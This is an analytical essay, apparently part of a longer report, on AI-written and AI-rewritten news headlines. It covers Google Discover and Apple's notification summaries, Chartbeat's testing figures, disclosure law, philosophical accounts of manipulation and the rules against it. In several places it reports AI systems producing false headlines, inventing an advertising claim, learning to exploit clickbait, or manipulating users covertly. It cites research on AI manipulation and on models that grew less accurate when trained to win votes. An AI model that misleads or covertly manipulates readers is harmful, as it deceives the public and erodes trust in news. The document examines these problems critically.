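*Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, June 2026) reported that Google had also begun, sporadically, to replace links to publishers in Discover with AI-written posts summarising several related stories. One post replaced the headlines of 14 publishers that had covered Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert. Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the newspaper group Reach, could click through only to the main article, although the 14 articles took several different angles.

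Google seems to want more of this. In a November job listing, which Schwartz reproduced in *Google StarSearch, AIGC, Zero-History Discovery, Feed Ranking In Discover Job Posting* (2026), Google sought an engineer to make AI-generated content "a citizen across the stack" and described "rapidly pruning unengaged content". Google doesn't say in the listing that it will prune its own AI-written posts this way. If it did, the posts people engaged with would survive, and the feed would favour attention-winning wording even if nobody had trained a model to produce it.

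An internal Google roadmap goes further, describing a feed that could catch people up on events that no one has covered, according to *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026). Readers would have no source article to check. Google is also trying to keep other people's low-quality AI text out of Discover. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes slides in which Discover draws on signals that Google Search uses against "AI slop".

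### Apple's news summaries

Apple had a similar problem a year before Google. Its iPhones could combine several notifications from one app into a single AI-written line. In December 2024, the line for BBC News falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of a US health insurer, had shot himself. A summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

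Apple wanted to save people from reading many notifications, not to attract clicks, and shortening alone was enough to cause the errors. Dropping the word "warrant" turns a legal step into an event that never happened. Cutting "Council delays vote on school bus budget" to "Council votes on school bus budget" would cause the same kind of error.

In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries for news and entertainment apps. Later that year it brought them back as an option, with a warning that summarising can change a headline's meaning. Google kept its AI headlines after similar complaints. The companies may have acted differently partly because a false report of a suicide is worse than one about a phone charger, although the drone headline was also a serious error.

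Apple's system made these errors even though it wasn't designed to attract clicks, so an error in a catchy rewrite is not enough to show that the pursuit of clicks caused it. To test for that cause, researchers would need to compare rewrites made for clicks with equally short rewrites made for another purpose.

### Suggestions for editors

Newsrooms mostly use AI headlines more cautiously. The model proposes several, and an editor picks one, changes it or ignores them all. The *New York Times*, for example, told staff in early 2025 that they could use AI to suggest headlines for search engines but not to draft articles, according to the news site Semafor. This process resembles the old method Murphy recommended, in which the desk collects several headlines and picks the best, except that a model now supplies some of them.

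An editor who has read the story can catch a headline like "Steam Machine price revealed" at once, but one who is in a hurry or hasn't read to the end is more likely to miss it. *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's guidance now tells websites to fact-check AI-written content, including titles, by hand before publishing. Google doesn't give publishers a chance to do this for the headlines it writes for their stories in Discover.

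Some software both suggests headlines and tests them. Chartbeat, whose software publishers use to test headlines on their readers, added AI-generated suggestions in 2024. Its report *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* compares tests from January to June 2025 that included AI-assisted headlines with tests that didn't. "Lift" is the percentage gain from testing, and "engaged clicks" are clicks after which the visitor actively read the page for a while.

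| Average lift | AI-assisted tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, all tests | 32% | 6% |
| Click-through rate, winning headlines only | 55% | 50% |
| Engaged clicks, all tests | 38% | 7% |
| Engaged clicks, winning headlines only | 68% | 54% |

Chartbeat takes these figures as evidence that AI headlines perform better. The first row looks dramatic, but the second suggests that winning AI headlines were only slightly better than other winners. In tests that included both AI and original headlines, the two won almost equally often (27% of the time for AI headlines and 26% for originals).

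Most of the gap in the first row may come from how often a test produced a winner, since the lift from winning headlines differed only slightly between the two groups. Chartbeat doesn't explain how it scores a test without a winner. If it counts such a test as zero lift, an average lift of 32% overall and 55% among winners implies that about 58% of the AI-assisted tests had a winner. The same calculation gives 12% for the other tests.

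### Why these figures can't credit AI

Nobody assigned AI suggestions to stories at random. Editors chose when to use them, so the two groups of tests could differ in many other ways:

- Editors may turn to AI when the original headline is weak, which leaves more room for improvement.
- AI suggestions make it easy to test more versions, and the best of five will usually beat the best of two.
- The newsrooms that use AI may have more readers, so more of their tests reach a clear result.
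- Users flag AI headlines by hand, and they may be more likely to remember when the headline did well.

An invented example shows how strong the first of these effects could be. Suppose AI headlines are exactly as good as an editor's, but editors ask for them only when a headline is failing. Replacing a headline that has a 1% click-through rate with an ordinary one that gets 1.5% raises the rate by 50%. On other stories, an editor's new headline might raise the rate from 1.5% to 1.6%, an increase of about 7%. The AI-assisted tests would show about seven times the improvement, even though the editor could have written equally good headlines.

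Chartbeat also sells the tool, and it chose which comparisons to publish. Its numbers could mean that the AI suggestions are useful, or only that they encourage editors to test more, which Chartbeat itself mentions as a possible benefit. To tell these apart, it could switch the suggestions on for a random half of stories and compare the two halves, counting every story whether or not its editor used the suggestions. Meta's ten-week test assigned advertisers at random, but both groups had AI suggestions, from two different models, so it also can't show how much having suggestions helps.

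### Who gets the blame

When Google rewrites a headline, the publisher's name appears beside words the publisher didn't write, so readers may not know whom to blame for a bad one. In the December test, readers had to tap "See more" to find the label "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes". MobileSyrup notes that the label didn't specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both. The rewrites in Search had no label.

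Editors fear that their publications will lose trust as a result. Louisa Frahm, who directs search strategy at ESPN, wrote that if a platform alters a headline and misrepresents the facts, "long-term audience trust will be compromised". This is plausible, but it is a prediction. The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies the Search test as having already harmed people by spreading misinformation. However, that assessment is AI-generated and cites no measurement of how many readers believed a false headline or whom they blamed.

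Publishers can now opt out of some of this. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let websites withhold their content from its AI search features without being ranked lower elsewhere. Google had until 3 December to comply, and has three more months to offer the choice for individual pages. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that the setting is rolling out and covers Discover's AI features. Sites that opt out get no traffic from those features. It is less clear whether a rewritten headline on an otherwise ordinary link counts as one of these features.

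The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) also requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately. This should help readers find the original article. But where Google has written the headline, naming the publisher more prominently could lead more readers to think the publisher wrote it, unless Google makes clear that it did. The CMA rejected a special complaints process for wrong attributions because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of several billion websites. It pointed instead to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but readers who believe a false headline are unlikely to use them to report it.

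### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The disclosure must be clear and appear no later than the reader's first exposure to the text. A label behind a "See more" button would probably not meet this requirement.

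Text is exempt from the disclosure requirement if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption covers most of what newsrooms do with AI headlines. If an editor at the local paper approves "Your school bus money: councillors put off decision", the paper doesn't have to say that a model wrote it. The same is true of "School bus chaos as council abandons families", because the exemption depends on who is responsible for the text, not on whether it is accurate.

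An automatic rewrite that no editor sees would not seem to qualify, so whether the duty applies to a rewrite in Discover would depend on its subject. A ban on foreign drones is plainly a matter of public interest, but a games console may not be. Most advertisements for ordinary products probably fall outside this rule, so an advertiser could publish a model's rewrite of one without a label.

### How readers regard AI-written headlines

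In surveys, people are less comfortable with news the more AI is involved in making it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six countries, found that 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, 43% with news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. A headline that a model suggests and an editor approves belongs in the middle category, while Google's automatic rewrites are closer to news made entirely by AI. Only a third of people thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

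Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Altay and Gilardi attribute it to readers assuming that AI had done all the work without supervision.

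In a survey by Gherheș and colleagues, Romanian students judged ChatGPT's informative headlines the clearest and most honest, without knowing that AI had written any of the headlines. So people may object to AI headlines in principle and still choose them when they can't tell that AI wrote them. This gives publishers a commercial reason to omit an AI label wherever the law allows. A more specific label, such as "AI suggested this headline and an editor checked it", might reduce trust less, because it corrects the assumption that nobody supervised the AI.

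## When rewriting for attention becomes manipulation

Labeling a headline as model-written doesn't settle whether its wording manipulates readers. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so nearly all rewriting for clicks qualifies on some accounts and only a small part of it on others.

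### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it, or if it undermines assumptions they can usually rely on. Manipulators typically exploit weaknesses in how people decide, such as biases or strong emotions, and are more effective when they know a particular person's weaknesses. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes this exploitation part of the definition, but *Online Manipulation* strictly requires only that the influence be hidden.

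Their example is a martini lover who shouldn't drink. If friends parade martinis in front of this person, they are tempting but not manipulating, because anyone can see what they are doing. If friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, they are manipulating, even though the articles are true and the person agrees that drinking is a bad idea. An influence can count as open even if people don't understand every psychological mechanism behind it. Smokers roughly know why a cigarette packet carries a gruesome picture. But if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated. AI researchers still use definitions like this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user can't see.

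In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt, hidden or not, to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. Noggle summarises this account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains that these norms are the ones the influencer accepts. An editor who sincerely thinks a delayed vote is a crisis therefore isn't manipulating anyone by calling it one. Noggle's broader 2025 version treats manipulation as getting people to make a mistake, which can be a faulty attitude or a choice against their own better judgement.

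Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence, which means trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they may have for doing so. Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, because some of it happens in plain view. For example, a Twitter user knows that radicals write posts to push her buttons, and still comes away more resentful. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, targets could prevent it by seeing through it. Victims would then be partly at fault for failing to notice, and governments could treat educating the public as a complete solution. Susser and colleagues disagree that influence in plain view can be manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence, could resist it and gives in anyway has acted on bad reasons but has still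 made their own decision.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wrote about systems that may influence people in ways no designer intended. They don't settle on one definition, and instead set out four things to ask about:

- **Incentives:** Does influencing people increase the system's reward in training?
- **Intent:** Does the system behave as if it were planning how that influence will serve its objective?
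- **Covertness:** How unaware are people of the influence?
- **Harm:** Are people worse off than they would have been without it?

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they find problems with measuring it and the other three features they consider, which are incentives, intent and harm. For example, a system can have an incentive to manipulate that it never acts on. To measure harm, researchers have to decide what people would otherwise have believed and which changes in belief are bad, and both questions are politically contentious.

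### An argument against rewriting for clicks

Suppose a publisher trains a model on click-through rates, or has it write fifty headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks. A critic could argue as follows:

1. People who optimise wording for clicks choose it for its effect on behaviour, whatever reasons readers have for reading the story.
2. Influence chosen this way is manipulative.
3. Manipulation is wrong unless something justifies it.
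4. Therefore, rewriting for clicks is wrong unless something justifies it.

The most serious objection to step 1 is that clicks are evidence of readers' reasons. A parent clicks on a headline about school buses because their child rides one. An editor who tests headlines to find the one that makes this relevance clear is helping the parent, and good editors have always sought attention for stories they think matter. The 1960 rewrite about soil acidity that Murphy tested on farmers showed its relevance in roughly this way, by opening with their own fields instead of a national trend.

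But a headline can also win clicks by misleading people, and neither a click count nor the formula Meta used to train AdLlama distinguishes misleading headlines from accurate ones. A good editor rejects a misleading headline even if it ranks first, which a pure optimiser would not do. An editor who approves whatever ranks first makes little difference. So step 1 is true of a system that optimises for clicks alone, but false of a newsroom where someone who has read the story can reject the top headline and sometimes does.

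### Is wording chosen this way manipulative?

Step 2 may be too broad. People dress up for job interviews to make an impression, and safety campaigns use graphic pictures of road accidents. Both choose their methods for effect, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats neither as clearly manipulative.

Every headline has to lead with something, so some influence on readers is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify a misleading emphasis. The encyclopedia has a reply to a similar defence of "nudges", small changes to how choices are presented. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door.

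The charge of covering too much is harder to answer. For Susser and colleagues, wording chosen for its effect is manipulative only if its influence is hidden. Readers know that publishers want them to click, much as smokers know what the warnings are for. But readers also rely on headlines to reflect their articles, so a rewrite that gets more clicks by misrepresenting the article has a hidden influence. One that gets them by using shorter words doesn't. On Noggle's account, too, shorter words aren't manipulative unless they lead readers into a mistake. Only Klenk's definition comes close to supporting step 2 as it stands.

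Another objection is that a language model may have no intent. Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional, and a model that has learned to write "shocking" because that word wins doesn't obviously intend to hide anything. The encyclopedia lists several responses: dropping the requirement for intent, calling the model's influence "manipulation-like", or looking for the fault in the people who built the system. The last is the most convincing. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about how. A publisher that rewards a model for clicks and never checks the wording has both that aim and that recklessness.

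Researchers can also describe what the model does without deciding whether it has a mind. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest asking whether manipulative text comes from imitating training data, from rewards in later training or from the prompt. The answer helps assign responsibility. If a model exaggerates because its developer rewarded clicks, the developer can change the reward, but if it exaggerates because a user wrote "make this shocking", the user is more to blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that analysing a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

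### Is manipulation wrong by default?

Most philosophers deny that manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has probably done the right thing. Step 3 is only the weaker claim that manipulation needs a justification, but some philosophers reject even that. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to smooth over awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices. A defender of catchy headlines could add that readers are only choosing whether to spend a minute on an article.

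*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons to keep the presumption. Manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. The second reason applies especially well to headlines. A publisher can't know whether a story about buses is worth a given reader's time, but the reader usually can, if the headline includes the facts needed to decide. A misleading headline does little harm to any one reader, but if it wastes 30 seconds for each of a million readers, it wastes more than 8,000 hours in total.

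A small wrong also needs only a small justification. A publisher might say that the clicks pay for reporting, which is a reasonable defence if no honest headline would have earned nearly as many. The publisher would have to test honest headlines to know that.

The larger problem is that steps 2 and 3 work best with different definitions of manipulation. Klenk's broad definition counts wording chosen only for clicks as manipulative, but Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as bad in itself and suspects it is often permissible, as when parents influence young children. On the narrower definitions, a presumption against manipulation is plausible, but many rewrites for clicks aren't manipulative. So the argument doesn't show that all such rewriting needs a justification. It does show this for rewrites that win clicks by misleading readers or by influencing them in ways they couldn't reasonably notice.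 A publisher who optimises for clicks without checking the results is likely to produce some rewrites of this kind, and is responsible for them.

### Four test cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular rewrites:

- **The reminder:** A health service changes "Flu vaccination starts Monday" to "Your flu vaccination starts Monday". Suppose that this does help people remember it, although the experiments on adding pronouns to headlines had mixed results.
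- **The missing fact:** The local paper runs "What the council just did to your child's school bus" above its story about the delayed vote.
- **The fear:** A news app infers from a parent's reading history that the parent worries about road accidents. It puts "Will your child be walking that road alone?" above the same story.
- **The fan:** A reader recognises clickbait, enjoys it and clicks on it for fun.

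| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty attitudes or mistakes (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Incentives, intent, covertness and harm (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | No | No | Only if the sender doesn't care whether it reveals a reason | Little covertness or harm |
| Missing fact | Yes, if readers expect the headline to reflect the story | Yes, if the writer expects readers to assume a cut | Yes, if chosen only for clicks | Some covertness, usually little harm |
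| Fear | Yes | Yes, if the fear is out of proportion | Yes, if chosen only for clicks | High covertness, possible harm |
| Fan | No | Only if the reader clicks against their own better judgement | Yes, if chosen only for clicks | No covertness, so persuasion |

The reminder resembles real uses of language models. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes research that compared COVID-19 vaccination messages written by GPT-3 with official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Readers can see who sent such a message and why, and the word "your" is accurate for anyone eligible. Klenk's account has the odd result that two health services could send identical reminders and only one would be acting manipulatively, because its staff cared only about recall. The account is therefore useful for judging how an organisation chooses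 its wording, but nobody could apply it just by reading the text.

True statements can manipulate by leaving out a fact. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real crashes. The school bus headline is similar, since the council did do something. But withholding a fact isn't enough to mislead. "The council has decided what to do about the school bus budget. Find out here" also makes readers click for the outcome, but it is open about what they are missing and doesn't hint at a cut. On Noggle's account, that hint makes the original headline manipulative.

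The fear case resembles a practice reported at Facebook. In 2017, an Australian newspaper described a leaked document about how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "stressed" or "a failure". Facebook denied offering such targeting, but Susser and colleagues regard the practice described as manipulative "beyond any doubt". It is hidden, aimed at individuals and designed to exploit a weakness. The targeting is also hidden in the fear case, because the parent can't tell that a neighbour saw a calmer headline.

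The evidence on how well such tailoring works is mixed. Noels and colleagues cite one study in which people judged political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality, and another in which tailored messages from GPT-4 did no better than good general ones. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation excludes failed attempts, so they use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. By this standard, the news app could be at fault even if the headline had no effect.

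Tailoring to a fear can also be helpful. If the delay really means that some children will have to walk along a dangerous road, their parents have good reason to worry and would want to know. The app could then write "Bus delay may affect pupils on Mill Road" and add that it chose the story because the parent follows road safety. It would still be using the parent's reading history to influence them, but it would be doing so openly.

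Carroll and colleagues would say that the fan has been persuaded, since the fan knows about the influence and agrees to it. But someone who enjoys teasing headlines about celebrities hasn't agreed to be misled about the school bus. People can also enjoy something in the moment and wish they did less of it, which would be a possible mistake on Noggle's 2025 account. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A news app could similarly let users choose between plain and playful headlines. But its owner would have a financial reason to ignore some of their answers, and a playful headline shown to everyone would still reach people who chose plain ones.

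### Is it better to aim for memory than for clicks?

Making a true message more memorable is usually easier to defend than writing for clicks. The health service's reminder is useful to people who remember it on Monday, even if they never open a link. A headline written for clicks often works by leaving out what readers want to know, so those who scroll past learn less, as in Serra-Garcia's experiment.

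Making a text memorable doesn't necessarily benefit its readers. An advertising slogan that people can't forget may be useless to them. If the message is false, making it memorable could do more lasting harm than making it clickable. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline can at least find the truth in the article, while someone who only remembers the headline may keep the false belief.

Research on repetition supports this worry. Jones and Bergen note that some studies suggest mere exposure to a claim can make it more believable because it becomes familiar. In one of these, *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that people rated false headlines as more accurate if they had seen them once before. The effect lasted at least a week and appeared even for stories labeled as disputed by fact-checkers, but not for completely implausible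 claims.

False information can also keep influencing people who know it has been corrected. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire. They read early on that oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet had caused the fire, and later that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the smoke. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire.

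These experiments tested repeated and corrected claims but didn't compare memorable and dull versions of the same falsehood, so they don't establish that catchier wording makes a false belief harder to correct. It is a reasonable guess, because a false headline that people recognise days later will feel familiar, and the correction may be less memorable. If the local paper had run "School bus chaos as council abandons families", it would do better to follow up with "School buses still running while council delays budget vote" than with "There is no school bus chaos", which mostly repeats the error without giving readers something else to believe.

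A writer who wants text to be remembered should check facts more strictly than one who wants clicks, because a false claim is worse if people remember it for years. For example, SI and colleagues' model invented a calorie claim in an advertisement it wrote.

### Ten headlines a day

Rewriting for attention might be wasteful even if no single rewrite manipulates anyone. If people open ten headlines a day however they are worded, rewriting can move clicks from one outlet to another but can't increase the total.

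Suppose two equally good outlets each get five clicks a day from a typical reader when both use plain headlines. If only one rewrites its headlines, it gets seven and the other gets three. If both rewrite, each gets five again. Suppose also that rewriting reduces readers' trust in an outlet, a loss equivalent to one click a day. The table shows the result for each outlet after subtracting that loss.

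| | B keeps plain headlines | B rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps plain headlines** | A 5, B 5 | A 3, B 6 |
| **A rewrites** | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A does better by rewriting whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if B refrains, and 4 instead of 3 if B rewrites. The same is true for B, so both rewrite and get 4, although they would have had 5 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It existed before language models, but they remove one reason for holding back because rewriting with them takes almost no time or money. *Moloch's Bargain*, in which training models to win simulated votes made some of them less accurate, takes its name from races of this kind.

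One reply is that the total isn't fixed, since better headlines might draw people away from games or videos, or get them to read more news. In the example, if both outlets rewrite, each ends up with half the total minus one. That is more than the five each had before only if readers open more than twelve headlines a day, an increase of over 20%. Even a large increase might only mean that news had taken time from something else people valued.

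If both outlets make their headlines clearer, their gains in clicks may cancel out, but readers will still find it easier to choose what to read. This kind of competition is ordinary and healthy. The dilemma harms the public only to the extent that outlets compete by misleading, hiding information or exaggerating, so the question is again whether the headlines are faithful to the articles.

If models make every outlet's headlines sound alike, a plain headline could eventually stand out enough to draw more attention than a catchy one. This would limit the race to write catchier headlines, but an outlet can't know in advance when it will happen.

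### Who pays for lost trust

Reputation could stop the race if outlets lost enough clicks by misleading readers. Suppose an outlet that rewrites its headlines loses three clicks a day through lost trust, instead of one. An outlet that rewrites alone then gets 4 clicks (7 − 3), fewer than the 5 it gets from plain headlines. If its rival rewrites, the outlet gets 2 by rewriting too and 3 by keeping its headlines plain. Each outlet therefore does better with plain headlines whatever its rival does, so no outside rule is needed.

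This only works if readers know which outlet to blame. People who see headlines in a feed may not notice the publisher and may conclude that news in general is unreliable. Suppose the same loss of three is split between both outlets, 1.5 each.

| What the outlets do | Rewriting outlet | Plain outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rewrites | – | 5 each |
| One rewrites | 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
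| Both rewrite | 5 − 3 = 2 each | – |

Each outlet again does better by rewriting, getting 5.5 instead of 5 if the other doesn't rewrite and 2 instead of 1.5 if it does. But now both outlets end up with 2 instead of 5, which is worse than in the original example. When a platform such as Google rewrites headlines under a publisher's name, the party that chooses the wording may bear even less of the harm.

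The evidence that catchy headlines reduce trust is weak. Tucker's experiments found no such effect, though many of the students whom Gherheș and colleagues surveyed expected to lose trust. The results may differ because a few headlines in an experiment do less damage than months of exposure, or because people overestimate how much they would mind. The numbers in the example therefore illustrate where the harm could fall and aren't estimates of its size.

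Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI-written messages on both sides of an argument will cancel each other out. This could be true of their effects on opinion or clicks, but lost trust wouldn't cancel out. If two parties both exaggerate, voters may hold the same opinions on the issue as before but believe less of what either party says, including accurate warnings.

Platforms can change the incentives more easily than a single outlet can. Carroll and colleagues note that recommendation companies have had to deliberately demote clickbait, which they take as some evidence that the systems had learned to exploit it. In the first example, a penalty that cut the rewriter's gain from two clicks to half a click would make rewriting a net loss once lost trust was counted. Some platforms have also considered optimising for long-term measures instead of clicks, partly to reduce clickbait.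 Carroll and colleagues warn that this could reward slower, harder-to-detect influence, such as gradually making users dependent on the platform.

### What the law forbids

The law covers much less than any of the philosophical accounts. Apart from its labelling duties, the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers a practice only if all of these conditions hold:

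1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The headline "What the council just did to your child's school bus" might meet the third condition, since some parents will click who otherwise wouldn't. It clearly fails the fourth, because a wasted minute isn't significant harm. A rewrite that frightened people into stopping a necessary medicine could meet the fourth condition. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Those categories don't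 include a parent's fear of road accidents.

The word "purposefully" again raises the question of intent. While the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argued that an AI system that manipulates people in a systematic pattern can have intent in the relevant sense, even if it doesn't reason as a human does. It also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, which is a useful sign of manipulation but can mislead. The final text covers distortion even when it is an effect and not the aim, and the Act's preamble says that the harm doesn't have to be intended. The preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

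Consumer law is more likely to cover a misleading advertisement, because it doesn't require significant harm. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an advertisement is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. An advertisement can be misleading even if every statement in it is correct, and leaving out important information can also break the rules. Under the European Commission's guidance, clicking on a link counts as such a decision. An advertiser who published a model's invented claim about low-calorie ice cream could therefore be liable, even if no one meant to deceive. Britain has similar rules, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them.

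In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Its policy also covers deception in the first contact with a consumer, so an advertiser who gets a click with a false promise may break the law even if the next page is accurate.

These rules apply to companies promoting or selling something. A headline that advertises a subscription might fall under them, but ordinary news reporting mostly doesn't. If the local paper published "School bus chaos as council abandons families", it would probably break neither the AI Act's ban nor consumer law, even though the headline is false. On Noggle's account, the headline would also be manipulative if its writer knew it was false.
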